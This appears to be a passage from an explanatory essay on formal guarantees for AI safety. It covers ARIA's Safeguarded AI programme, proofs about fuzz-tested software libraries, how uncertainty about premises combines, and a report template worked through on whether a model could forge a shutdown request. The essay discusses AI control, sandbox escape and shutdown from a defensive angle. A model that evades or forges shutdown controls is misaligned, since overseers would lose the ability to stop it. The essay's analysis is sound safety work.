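A world model can also include uncertainty about its own accuracy. In a simple example from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the AI provably meets its specification for n steps within the model, it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

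### What became of the ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

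In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies would probably produce the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The plan had depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA considers that hypothesis falsified. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

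ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and does not report that anyone tried and failed to write a good enough world model. Still, the programme has moved towards software, where world models are much easier to write. ARIA hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the programme's tools improve. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so some of the funding goes to tools that help people audit them. Another planned tool would check, while an AI is working, whether new observations fit the world model. It would test that premise continuously, but might detect an error only after something has gone wrong.

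### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. A proof can only be about a model of the world, and biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with perfect rules, a prediction would require data about the starting conditions that nobody can collect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine. People would have to infer these facts from observations and allow for uncertainty about them.

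In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects more generally that many papers claim too much for formal verification, though he likes it and maintains a popular tool for testing software. He says of the three-component approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't. His example of a hopeless case is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

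Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and explicit beliefs are easier to test than hidden ones. But Hatfield-Dodds's list of threats would also make beliefs explicit, with much less work, so the reply does not show that the proof is worth having.

They also argue that an AI powerful enough to be a serious danger must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs an accurate model only of what its own plan involves, while a guarantee requires a model that covers every way the AI could cause harm.

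The best reply is that, instead of verifying an existing system, engineers can design one for which a useful theorem needs only a few narrow, checkable premises. How well this works depends on the specification. Proving that a program never crashes requires a model of the program and the machine it runs on, but proving that nothing it sends will ever trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server would require a model of every server.

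### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The reply works well for ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the method as turning tests into proofs.

The tests were fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large amounts of semi-random data and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can only try some inputs, while the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property and its conditions. On any input of this size, the test program exits normally,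 without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The premises are that:

- the processor follows the RISC-V instruction set as modelled,
- Linux behaves as modelled,
- the program runs as a single thread, includes all the code it needs, and has a fixed memory budget.

Each premise is narrow, and people know how to test it, for example by running the same instructions on a chip and on the model and comparing the results. Sometimes they can prove a premise instead. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes a proof, with some caveats, that the design of the Ibex processor performs the same memory operations as the RISC-V specification, in the same order, forever. The two results can't be combined yet, because Ibex is a small processor for embedded devices and cannot run ordinary Linux. And as Fetzer would point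 out, even with a proof of the design, the manufactured chip still has to be tested.

Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so for them the first premise is false. This limit may not last long. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Malte Leip (2026) presents a proof about an entire compiled Linux program for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Both projects verify the compiled program rather than the source code, so neither has to assume that the compiler has no bugs.

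The theorems cover only 239 entry points, and the libraries may have other bugs. A function that returns a wrong answer can still satisfy the property if it doesn't crash and no assertion catches the mistake. For some libraries, Claude fixed bugs before proving the property, so those theorems apply only to the repaired code.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen, whose formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in a dependency that the proof did not cover. Symbolic Software argues that it makes no difference to affected users which layer had the bug. The harm to them is the same, but the distinction helps whoever has to fix the bug. If the proof is sound, the fault must be in something the proof assumed, and people can use a good list of premises to decide where to look.

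AI companies could use verified software to make it harder for a model to escape from a sandbox or for a thief to steal its weights. Proofs about this software don't show what a model will try to do. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can substitute for work on the safety of the AI itself.

### How doubts about premises combine

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could make its shutdown system accept a forged request. The argument that it could not has four premises: the hardness assumption behind the signatures is true, the model cannot get more computing power than the developer estimates, it cannot read the secret key, and the shutdown software checks signatures correctly. Suppose also that a reviewer gives each premise a probability of 0.95, a figure invented for this example.

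If the premises are independent, all four hold with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, the probability could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95. Suppose there are 100 equally likely possibilities and each premise is false in five of them. All four premises hold in 80 possibilities if no two are ever false together, and in 95 if all four are false in the same five. In general, the probability that every premise holds is at least 1 minus the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the probability of the least likely premise.

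| Number of premises, each at 0.95 | All hold, if independent | All hold, if dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 to 0.95 |

The safety case built on debate had fourteen main premises, so even a reviewer who was fairly confident of each could not be confident that all were true.

A figure of 0.81 leaves a 19% chance that some premise is false, which is not the same as a 19% chance of a forgery. When a premise is false, the theorem doesn't establish whether a forgery would succeed. It might still fail, for example because the shutdown software has a bug that the model never finds. If the reviewer thinks forgeries would fail half the time when some premise is false, the overall probability of safety is 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.91. The 0.5 is the reviewer's judgement and does not follow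 from the theorem.

Doubt about the premises can also make a very small bound in the theorem almost irrelevant. Suppose the theorem limits the chance of a forgery to 1 in 250 billion. With up to 0.20 of doubt about the premises, the reviewer can only conclude that the chance is at most about 0.20. Making the theorem's bound a thousand times smaller would not noticeably change that figure. Raising confidence in any one premise from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut the total doubt by 0.04, so the reviewer should start with the premise that is easiest to check.

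### Proxies and correlated evidence

The individual figures may be wrong as well. Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that alignment can't be measured directly, so researchers have to use proxies, such as tests on a weaker model. A reviewer who writes 0.95 next to a premise may be 95% sure of the test result rather than the premise. If a model that really passes the test has an 80% chance of satisfying the premise, the evidence supports a probability of only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

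Another reason is that pieces of evidence can share a mistake. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so three copies acting as reviewers may all miss a flaw that at least one of three people would catch. Suppose a premise is as likely to be true as false, and three tests each detect a false premise 80% of the time and never flag a true one. If all three find nothing and their misses are independent, the probability that the premise is true rises to 1/(1 + 0.2³), or about 0.99. If they all miss exactly the same cases, the second and third tests add nothing, and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. For four such premises, the guaranteed minimum probability that all are true is about 0.97 if the tests are independent and only 0.33 if they miss the same cases.

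Tests that tend to fail together provide less evidence than independent tests. Dependence between premises is easy to confuse with this but has the opposite effect, since premises that tend to fail together are more likely to all hold than independent premises with the same individual probabilities.

### How well AI models judge safety research

Developers will be tempted to let AI models decide whether a proxy is good, which is similar to judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety experiments, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. It kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident which was better, and estimates that human researchers agree with these judgments 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.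 Guessing on 92 pairs typically gives a score about five points away from 50%, so Fable 5's figure is rough, but it is well below the human one.

Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter, which is again the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For now, a developer has good reason to let a model design and run a test of a premise, but much less reason to accept its opinion that the test was the right one.

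TASTE is indirect evidence about judging premises. How good a proposal is can depend on what a researcher values, whereas an empirical premise is true or false. On the other hand, Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which people agreed, and experts often disagree about the premises that matter most in a safety case.

### A template for reporting a result

Engineers who verify software have some experience explaining their results to people who won't read the proofs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalize a software toolkit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the fixes but point out that the exercise did not prove the code correct. Cody Gunton reviewed a 2025 announcement about verifying all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. He found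 that the work established strong security properties for certain parts, and he described its known limits and some gaps discovered later.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) recommends stating what was verified, against which specification, on what trust assumptions and with what limits. The cryptographic project mlkem-native does this in a public file that sets out what its developers have proved, what they assume and where the gaps are. The developers also ask readers to report risks missing from the file.

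A report on an alignment theorem can follow the same plan, in four parts:

1. *Theorem.* Give the formal statement, an explanation of each definition in plain words, and the axioms the proof uses. Say who checked the statement for misformalization.
2. *Premises.* List them all, and mark each as mathematical, measurable or a matter of judgement.
3. *Evidence for each premise.* Describe the test, its date and the result that would have counted against the premise. Say which pieces of evidence come from the same model, dataset or team.
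4. *Residue.* State which parts of the original question the theorem leaves open, and who has to decide them.

Here is how it might look for the question about forged shutdown requests:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theorem | A program that takes at most 2⁹⁰ steps and cannot read the key forges a signature with probability below 1 in 250 billion, if premise 1 is true |
| Premise 1: the hardness assumption is true (mathematical, unproved) | Failed attacks by specialists, and by models at least as capable as this one |
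| Premise 2: the model commands at most 2⁹⁰ steps (measurable) | Training records, a limit on its output, and checks that it cannot rent other computers |
| Premise 3: the model cannot read the key (measurable) | The key is on separate hardware, and hired attackers failed to extract it |
| Premise 4: the shutdown software checks signatures correctly (mathematical for the code, measurable for the machine) | A proof about the compiled program, and tests on the machine that runs it |
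| Shared evidence | The same team tested premises 3 and 4 |
| Residue | Whether the model obeys a genuine request, whether it can stop one from arriving, and who should hold the key |

Readers who distrust an entry can substitute their own probability and redo the sum. Each entry also needs a date because later findings can undermine its evidence. If the signatures had used HAWK, the entry for premise 1 would have become outdated on July 28, 2026, when Anthropic published its attack on HAWK.
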